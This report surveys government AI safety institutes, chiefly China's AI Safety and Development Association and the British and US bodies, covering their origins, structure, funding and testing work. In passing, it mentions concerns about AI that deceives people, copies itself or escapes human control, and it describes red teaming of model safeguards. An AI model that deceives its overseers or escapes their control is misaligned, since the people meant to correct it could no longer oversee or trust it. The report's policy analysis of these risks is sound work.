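# Government AI safety institutes: China's AI Safety and Development Association and its counterparts in other countries

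## What a national AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests or writes guidance on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India, Australia and the European Union now have bodies that do some or all of the same work, often under other names. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025 as a network of eight existing institutions. Very few of these bodies can order companies to do anything. The better-equipped ones have staff who can test whether a new model would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, and report what they find to their government.

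### Bletchley Park and the spread of the model

The British institute grew out of a team that the government announced in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The following week, his government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the summit's opening day, the US vice president said in a speech at the US embassy in London that she and President Biden had established a US AI Safety Institute (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). The institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency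 for measurement and technical standards, according to *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023). It would help develop standards for testing models and provide test environments for outside researchers.

Britain launched its own institute the next day, 2 November. Ministers promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to test models before and after release, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework". The institute's initial role was deliberately narrow. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that it took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the search for uses of AI in public services stayed in the ministry.

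Singapore agreed at Bletchley to build testing tools with the British, and Japan set up an institute in February 2024. Governments meeting in Seoul that May agreed on a network of institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China had sent a delegation to Bletchley, led by a vice minister of science and technology, and had signed the summit's declaration. But *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), by the Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy DigiChina, does not list China among the network's ten founding members. DigiChina thought this was partly because China had no institute to send.

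### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) sorts the institutes' work into three functions (research, standards and cooperation) and finds that evaluation is central to all three. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections hold. The institutes focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers fit these models with safeguards that make them refuse or block harmful requests. Testers attack the safeguards by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. When testing for a dangerous skill, they often measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the means they already had. A chatbot that only repeats textbook information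 gives little uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

The NIST unit has had three names in three years, so this report calls it the US center. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records the center's recent assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and test it without the developer's consent, whereas testing a closed model requires the company's cooperation.

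A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one, because a better prompt or a longer attempt might have brought the ability out. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), acknowledged that evaluations might miss the limits of what a system can do and might fail to establish that its safeguards work. The government gave this as its reason for funding basic safety research alongside the tests.

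Standards work turns what testers learn into advice that others can use. The US center has issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, according to a NIST news list. (In autumn 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).) Most institutes develop standards but do not set them. Araujo and colleagues describe development as identifying good practice and writing it down, and setting as turning guidelines into rules that are often enforceable.

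Cooperation is the least clearly defined of the functions. Its clearest early product was a report on the state of the science, which countries at Bletchley agreed to support. The UK government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group, and its institute provided the secretariat. The report was meant to summarize existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, without making policy recommendations, so that governments with very different policies could at least argue from the same evidence. An interim version came out in May 2024.

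Not every institute does all of this fully. As of 2024, Araujo and colleagues expected Britain and the United States to develop new tests and Japan to use them, since the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

### How an institute differs from its neighbours

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) uses car safety to show how an AI safety institute differs from a regulator. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. An AI safety institute can run comparable tests on AI models and may publish the data, but it does not prescribe standards. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. A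 company therefore cannot fail the British institute's tests in any legal sense or properly advertise that it passed them. The EU AI Office is the exception, since it both tests models and enforces the EU's AI Act.

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization consult broadly, which makes them slow. An institute can put specialists on a new problem quickly, and Araujo and colleagues expected the results to feed into the standards bodies' procedures. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where the institute is part of a standards agency. In Britain, a separate organization, the AI Standards Hub under the Alan Turing Institute, took on standard-setting.

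Model evaluation was already growing quickly inside companies and a few private groups by early 2023, before any government institute existed. A company's own safety team knows its model better than any outsider does, but the UK government had three complaints about relying on such teams: outsiders could not verify their results, there was no common standard of quality, and tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only a state holds. Access to that knowledge also separates an institute from private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test frontier models with much the same techniques. A government also has more bargaining power than a nonprofit, because a company that turns it away may bring on regulation.

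It is unclear how much official status helps institutes. Araujo and colleagues say only that it has "likely" helped them get access to models. They cite Anthropic, which let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. They also cite press reports from the same year that other companies had failed to cooperate, though the institute denied this.

### The first-wave study

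The most careful definition comes from the same authors, who describe a first-wave institute as a small, technical government institution with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They add that it does not handle everything a government wants to do about AI and that it avoids heavy bureaucracy.

They counted seven jurisdictions with something like an institute: Britain, the United States, Japan, the European Union, Singapore, France and Canada. They included only the British, American and Japanese bodies in the first wave. The EU AI Office had far wider powers, France put more weight on innovation, and too little was public about the Singaporean and Canadian bodies to classify them. They also considered a "Chinese AI Safety Network" but left it out because it seemed to have little government involvement and had published almost nothing.

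Their brief names three difficulties. One is narrowness, on which critics raise opposing objections. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had argued that developers can game such tests, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about the hospital or office where people will use it. Groups in the United States worried instead that any emphasis on safety would slow American companies in their competition with China. Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute should publish its order of priorities, which would at least mean that it had chosen what to leave out.

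Institutes may also duplicate the work of standards organizations or of one another, since a test for whether a model helps with biological weapons need not differ much between Japan and the UK. The authors propose that countries specialize. Japan, for example, could study the control of computing power because of its place in the chip supply chain. But they acknowledge that under this arrangement it is unclear how information about a model should pass between a research institute and a body inside a regulator.

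The third difficulty, closeness to industry, looks the most serious because it follows from the design. An institute without legal powers depends on companies for early access to closed models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. Voluntary testing may also reduce support for binding rules. The authors propose openness and would leave regulation to other agencies, though they acknowledge that a single body with both the expertise and the powers might write sounder rules.

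This describes the autumn of 2024, and the set of institutes has changed a good deal since. South Korea, India, China and Australia have joined, so it is no longer limited to rich countries. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has moved from the technology ministry to the Cabinet Office. The US center fits the old definition less well than before. NIST still describes its agreements with developers as voluntary, but the center's tasks now include comparing American systems with those of "adversary" countries and protecting American companies from foreign regulation. It also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

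### Everyday harms and catastrophic risks

"Safety" covers two kinds of risk. Everyday harms, such as bias, breaches of privacy and illegal content, already happen, mostly to one person or group at a time. Catastrophic risks are rarer or still hypothetical, but far larger. They include biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which human overseers can no longer constrain what a system does. Harris called for action on both in her London speech, asking whether a faulty algorithm that takes away an elderly man's health plan is not "existential for him".

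Harms to society and help with weapons call for different tests. In its founding paper for the British institute, the UK government expected to study effects on society partly after release, using usage data and incident reports, because these harms depend on how people use a system. Testing whether a system helps with weapons is most useful before release and requires expertise that governments keep secret. In 2023 the British institute planned to cover both. The US center now names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its focus.

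Chinese guidance mixes the two and adds a political category. Araujo and colleagues describe a document on generative AI from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 told companies to test for ethnic discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. It also asked them to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, but required no specific measures against those risks.

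### The word *anquan*

One Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), covers that whole list. It means both "safety" and "security", and it forms part of the ordinary Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. DigiChina notes that at an international summit on AI, the intended sense is plainly "safety". Inside China the word keeps both meanings, and it was applied to AI before today's AI safety community took shape. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that now belongs to CnAISDA, published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018.

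Translators have to pick one English word for *anquan*, and their choice changes what a document seems to be about. A Chinese text on AI *anquan* may deal with hackers, forbidden speech, or a model that deceives its operators, but "AI safety" in an English title will lead many readers to expect only the last. The word also matters politically, because the balance between development and *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. This helps explain why the Chinese body has both words in its Chinese name, which translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

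The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so when Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, a Chinese translator could have kept the same word.

| Country or bloc | Main body, with the date of each name |
|---|---|
| Britain | Frontier AI Taskforce (September 2023, after five months as the Foundation Model Taskforce); AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
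| United States | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute (February 2024) |
| European Union | EU AI Office (2024) |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre (June 2022); Singapore AI Safety Institute (May 2024) |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute (November 2024) |
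| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute (November 2024) |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA (January 2025) |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute (January 2025) |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, CnAISDA (February 2025) |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute (November 2025) |

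## How the Chinese association was formed and is organized

A small group of academics and former officials did most of the work to create the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese press reports and party documents. Much of what follows relies on their account because little else about the founding is public.

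### The scientists and the Third Plenum

Some Chinese researchers had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s. This concern became part of policy in 2021, when an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. The body's chair was Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. But when regulators wrote binding rules in those years, first for recommendation algorithms, then for deepfakes and chatbots, they mainly wanted to stop such systems from spreading politically sensitive material.

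In 2023 Chinese scientists began signing warnings about AI published abroad. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a one-sentence statement in which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western experts draft joint statements on extreme risks. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that if nobody did anything, "we are going to be eliminated".

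After the Bletchley summit, these people had an institution to copy, but Singer and colleagues found no sign of a Chinese version until June 2024. That month, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, several Chinese panellists responding to the MIT professor Max Tegmark spoke enthusiastically about having a Chinese AI safety institute.

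A month later the Communist Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting to set economic and social plans for the next five years. Their decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". They listed it with public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity and did not specify the risks. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Some observers concluded that a national testing institute was coming, though the wording fit a regulator at least as well.

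### Rival candidates in Beijing and Shanghai

Several Chinese institutions already did part of the work of an AI safety institute. In October 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked bodies that foreign institutes might approach. Its five best candidates were CAICT for evaluations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, the standards committee TC260 for standards, and BAAI and a Tsinghua policy institute for international cooperation. None of the five did all of this work, so choosing one as the national institute would have meant passing over the others.

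New bodies also competed for the role. One, which DigiChina mentions only in passing, appeared in Shanghai in July 2024. Another, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), followed in September under Zeng's direction. It serves the Beijing municipality roughly as a national institute serves a country, and it appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. New websites also claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

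Zeng had started earlier than most, announcing the "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. Araujo and colleagues left this group out of their first-wave study. In a speech at the United Nations in September, he showed a slide that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute. DigiChina found a website from the same month with the same Chinese name and no people or organizations attached to it. Yet in late October and early November, AI policy experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its institute.

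China was not a member of the International Network when it first met that November, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, led by former vice minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, predicted in a preview, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), that the meeting would set a new direction for global AI governance. DigiChina collected guesses about why China was absent. Bureaucratic friction may have slowed the decision, or the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

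Neither DigiChina nor Singer and colleagues explain how the contest ended. The national body took the Chinese name on Zeng's slide, and his employer, the Academy's Institute of Automation, became a member, but neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group joined. Zeng has since continued to work outside the association. Liu Chao Lab's *Professor Chao Liu Joins the International Research Network on AI Development*, a notice from a Beijing Normal University laboratory, describes the start of an academic network called AIR Net in October 2025. According to the notice, Zeng chaired the inauguration with a Cambridge professor, in his role as director of the Beijing institute.

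### The launch in Paris

The association made its public debut on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads, organized the event. The Tsinghua institute's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that it brought together more than 60 experts and drew over 140,000 online viewers. Xue chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the Chinese side in dealings with the other institutes. He also tied it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic program China announced shortly before Bletchley.

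The foreign speakers included Tegmark, who wanted powerful systems to undergo safety evaluations before deployment, as drugs and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation argued that governments can mostly handle deepfakes and misinformation on their own, but that managing extreme risks such as loss of control requires coordination among the few countries with the most advanced systems. He thought a global network of safety institutes could be the basis for that coordination. This argument suited the hosts because China had advanced models but was not a member of the international network of institutes.

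The Tsinghua report lists no minister among the speakers. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris as Xi Jinping's special envoy, but his delegation kept a low profile, according to an attendee's account in Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*. Fu Ying argued publicly for cooperation at another side event and in an op-ed for the *South China Morning Post*. She admitted that few people saw much promise in scientific cooperation under the current geopolitical tensions, but asked the leading AI powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks anyway. She also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, arguing that they may be easier to misuse but that their transparency helps people find the problems.

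### Eight members and one hub

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, sorts the eight founding members into three types:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
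- **Government-affiliated think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

Most of these are natural choices. BAAI develops advanced models, but IAPS thought it contributed to safety mainly by bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together. The Shanghai AI Laboratory exists primarily to support the Chinese AI industry and has also published safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). CAICT evaluates models and has a leading role in the main industry alliance, so it has influence with companies, which a university lacks.

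CCID's presence in the association is puzzling because it has little connection to AI in particular. It provides research and technical services to the government, coordinates more than twenty industry organizations, including the semiconductor association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle coordination and support, as it does for the industry groups, or that it may speak for industrial development among the safety researchers.

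Tsinghua is one of the association's eight members, but its role is much larger than that suggests. The association's address and telephone number are at the university. Yao runs two Tsinghua units, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI, and also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a separate member. Tsinghua suits a body that deals with foreigners, since it began under American educational influence and has kept wide contacts abroad. It also has access to power, because Chinese leaders often take policy ideas from academics and university presidents are generally party officials.

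Singer and colleagues single out four people, who each bring different strengths to the association. Yao has scientific standing and has received a public letter of praise from Xi. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that treats AI safety as a global public good. Fu has diplomatic experience and has spent years in unofficial talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. The association's website did not mention her in mid-2025, although she was its most visible public voice. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction from AI and sits on a national committee that helps shape China's AI governance policy.

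Singer and colleagues think the network form let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others. It allowed the party to send recognized experts abroad while each institution kept its own work and stayed under its own ministry. It also left undecided which institution, if any, would eventually get powers over frontier models in China.

### Backing, money and legal status

The Chinese government supports the association, but the terms of that support remain unclear. In its report on the Paris launch, Tsinghua said the institutions had founded the association "under the support of the Chinese government", and Fu wrote much the same. For five months, only people close to the association made this claim. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, repeated it at the World AI Conference. He was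 the first official to confirm it publicly, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the Commission might be the sponsor. Huo's speech is consistent with that guess but does not prove it, and other agencies have also shaped Chinese AI rules, including the Cyberspace Administration, the science ministry and the industry ministry. It was still unclear in July 2026 who in the Chinese system is responsible for AI safety, according to the summary of Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech*.

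The association's legal form is also unclear. DigiChina saw no clear indication that it was a government office, though some members sit under ministries and the state supervises all of them. The regulatory news service MLex called it "semi-governmental" in *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit*, and the evidence hardly supports a more precise description. Neither DigiChina nor Singer and colleagues identify a charter or a registration, so it is uncertain whether the association could hire a researcher or sign an agreement in its own name, or whether Tsinghua would have to do it.

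Before the launch, the association's website named ten experts without giving their roles, and it named no director. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the same three Carnegie authors published in AI Frontiers in October 2025, lists several leaders from the website, including Zeng, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT. The article still found no dedicated staff, separate budget or Chinese-language site. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff.

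The association has no budget or staff of its own, but it can draw on its members' laboratories and salaried employees. All of its work therefore depends on institutions that have other priorities. In March 2025 the United States put one member, BAAI, on its Entity List, which bars organizations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but its limits on technical subjects are unclear enough to discourage people from talking to BAAI.

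### The names in Chinese and English

The Chinese name puts development before safety, and the English name reverses the order. The English name also omits "research" and translates the Chinese word for "network" as "association". Singer and colleagues interpret the different word order as a deliberate choice to emphasize safety to foreigners and development at home. They also suggest that "association" may have been used to avoid confusion with the International Network.

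The organizers did not use the English name consistently around the launch, even if someone had chosen its word order with foreign readers in mind. Fu called the body a "Network" in her English op-ed. The Tsinghua report, published the day after the Paris event, has "Development and Safety Association" in its headline and "Safety and Development Association" near its end. The Chinese name has stayed the same.

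### The six proposals

At the Paris event the association presented an initiative on international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages. In its English version the association proposes to:

1. Build a global framework for AI safety governance, with the United Nations as the central forum and the national institutes promoting dialogue and sharing good practice. The framework should keep the world informed about the most advanced systems and curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
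2. Cooperate against the misuse of AI, including disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion, and its use by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups.
3. Bring scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, and set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Countries should also spend more on safety research.
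4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and research among laboratories, companies and governments, and get standards organizations to work together.
5. Set up international research networks, scientific plans and expert panels to identify and assess global AI risks, and exchange technical tools.
6. Have the leading AI countries help developing ones with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety testing.

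The third proposal attracted the most attention abroad, and its English wording is stronger than the Chinese. The English version includes the phrase "early warning thresholds", which suggests defined levels of capability that would trigger a response. The Chinese version proposes only early warning about such systems, with no mention of thresholds. In the second proposal, "manipulation of public opinion" appears only in English. In the fifth, the expert panel's job includes testing and assessment in the Chinese version but only assessment in the English. These differences may only reflect hurried translation, but a foreign official who cites the thresholds to a Chinese counterpart may be citing something that is not in the Chinese version.

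The first proposal is harder to reconcile with Chinese practice. The Chinese text refers to the "distribution" of dangerous models, and Chinese companies are among the leading publishers of open-weight models. Nobody can recall these models once people have copied them, so any curb on distribution would have to work before release. Fu defended open release the same week, and the initiative contains no explanation of how the two positions fit together.

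All six proposals concern cooperation among countries and institutions. None commits the association to test models, or Chinese developers to submit them. The proposals give the United Nations the central role, as Chinese diplomacy usually does. The new element was that China would also deal with other countries' safety institutes.

### Activities since the launch

The association held its first large event after Paris in July 2025, when it organized the plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This was the conference's first main forum or plenary to focus explicitly on safety. Speakers at the three-hour session included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and the heads of both ministry think tanks. Yu Xiaohui, who leads CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI considered his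 warning significant because CAICT advises on policy and helps write standards. The association also released a revised set of voluntary company pledges at the session, which CAICT and its industry alliance had first issued in December 2024.

A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure during the same conference. Three Tsinghua units and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies co-hosted it. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands. The only detailed account is the organizers' own, in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

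Yao opened by dividing the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models, and argued that only open methods and reproducible tests would build trust. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities. Yao's colleague Xu Wei presented work on safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model. The participants then discussed several topics, including what role safety institutes should have. The account includes no test results and mentions no agreement on joint work, perhaps partly because the meeting was closed.

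Later activity by the association is hard to find. It does not appear in the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from August to October 2026, which cover a new Chinese safety framework, the talks with Washington and the risks of open-weight models, though headlines are weak evidence that it was idle. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that a new intergovernmental organization would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China launched that organization, WAICO, with 29 founding countries in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The association held its dialogue in the same week.

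In June 2025 Singer and colleagues concluded that the association's main function was to represent China abroad, and that it did not appear to be set up to test models itself. Evidence since then mostly supports their conclusions. Both Shanghai events brought Chinese and foreign experts together. The testing work at the 2026 dialogue came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and CAICT opened its first safety assessments of 2026 under its own name, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

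Their reading needs amending slightly, because in 2025 the association released the company pledges, which were aimed at Chinese developers, under its own name, although CAICT had done the work. In their 2026 account, the organizers also promised that the association would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote safety standards. This shows that they wanted a wider role for it than the dialogue and collaboration Xue had described at the Paris launch, but in 2026 the members were still doing the technical work.

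### Why the state supported it

There is good evidence that Chinese leaders took the risks of AI seriously. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior officials, told the World Economic Forum that unrestrained competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a term used in China for a likely danger that people neglect. The government's revised emergency plan, published in February, lists AI safety with animal epidemics and cybersecurity among the risks to monitor. In April the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. According to the official summary, AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" that call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed that session, said in Shanghai three months later that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control.

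The other explanation is that China wanted to take part in international discussions of AI safety. Other countries' safety institutes had begun to meet without it, and its government has sought a leading role in global AI governance since at least 2017. Singer and colleagues think this was probably the main reason the state backed the association, because the leadership's first priority was still economic growth through AI. The association gave China a way to join those discussions without placing any binding safety requirement on its developers.

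The two motives can easily coexist, but they should produce different kinds of organization. In 2025 the association had well-known experts, a name that foreigners would recognize and a website in English, all of which a government seeking representation abroad would need. It had no money, staff or right of access to Chinese developers' models, which a government chiefly trying to reduce risk would presumably have provided. Officials' domestic measures against risk, such as the emergency plan, did not depend on the association.

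The founders' motives look different from the state's. Xue's advisory body had asked for human control of AI in 2021, and Zeng had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, before any country had a safety institute. Singer and colleagues expected the association to matter mainly by giving such people standing in Chinese debates on regulation. In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged that the association had still taken "little substantive action" on risks of global scale.

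## The British and American institutes: authority, money and independence

The British institute and the US center both exist by executive decision. No statute defines their duties, and neither has any power to compel developers. By November 2026, the British institute had about eight times the US center's regular budget and had moved into the department that serves the prime minister. The US center at that point had no permanent director and had largely stopped publishing its assessments of models.

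### Britain: from the technology ministry to the Cabinet Office

The British institute, successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, spent its first two and a half years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government wanted the new name to reflect a focus on security risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute still studied the harms to society included in its original plan, and in December 2025 it reported that nearly one in ten British citizens used chatbots or similar systems for emotional purposes every week.

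In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology ministry and divided up its work. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* also places the institute in the Cabinet Office. The reorganization also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses 10 Downing Street and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister. Some reference works now list that office as the institute's parent. The government placed a new AI Taskforce there, responsible for strategy and growth and separate from the 2023 taskforce, but it assigned the institute simply to the Cabinet Office.

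Burnham could move the institute by announcement because no act of Parliament fixes where it belongs or what it does. A later prime minister could presumably shrink or close it in the same way.

The institute's staff make up for some of its missing powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The interim director who arrived in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work.

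Transformer compared the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. In these documents, the companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with finding none. This is suggestive evidence at best, since a company may fix a flaw that the US center found without mentioning it.

### The United States: one unit, three names

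President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST tasks that included guidance on red teaming and on watermarks for AI-generated content. The new American institute took on much of that work, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* (2024). Boak (2024), in *Biden administration names a director of the new AI Safety Institute*, writes that the order established the institute itself. On either account, the president was responsible for the institute's creation and Congress had no part in it.

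Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director in February 2024. Kelly was an economic adviser to Biden and had helped draft the order. Two months later Raimondo added five more leaders, including Paul Christiano, who had run the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. He was still the center's head of AI safety in July 2026, so the technical leadership has changed less than the directorship. The institute also set up a consortium of more than 200 universities, unions, nonprofits and other organizations to help carry out the order.

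Trump revoked the order soon after he took office in January 2025, and Kelly left in February. She had signed the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. When she left, nobody outside the administration knew its plans for the institute. The institute survived because the Commerce Department chose to keep it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and remain within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers.

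Lutnick presented the change as a release from regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a statement reprinted in Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. But the old institute had never had the power to limit anyone. At an awards ceremony a few days earlier, he had said that companies wanted a place to go to ask "Is this a safe model?" and that the government would not regulate the answer, which was much closer to what the institute already did. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports those remarks and lists the center's new tasks.

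The priorities did shift, toward foreign competitors and away from anything resembling social policy. Earlier in 2025, staff had been told to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" and to test tools that would strengthen America's global position in AI, according to a Wired report summarized by Capacity Media.

The autumn 2026 renaming, which introduced Trump's preferred term "Super Intelligence", changed even less. The center's current mandate repeats most of the 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017, carried the new term by 30 September.

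The center's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he had started as director. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, so he probably lost the job because of his former employer and not because of anything the center had done. Chris Fall was leading the center by July. Burns's replacement, apparently Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026). The Commerce Department formally makes the appointment, but Burns's removal suggests that the White House can veto it.

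### The executive order of June 2026

The administration's hands-off policy came under pressure in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that can carry out cyberattacks. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test their new models before release. Within a week the announcement was gone from the department's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told the center to take it down while they finished an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report from June reprinted by Hindustan Times.

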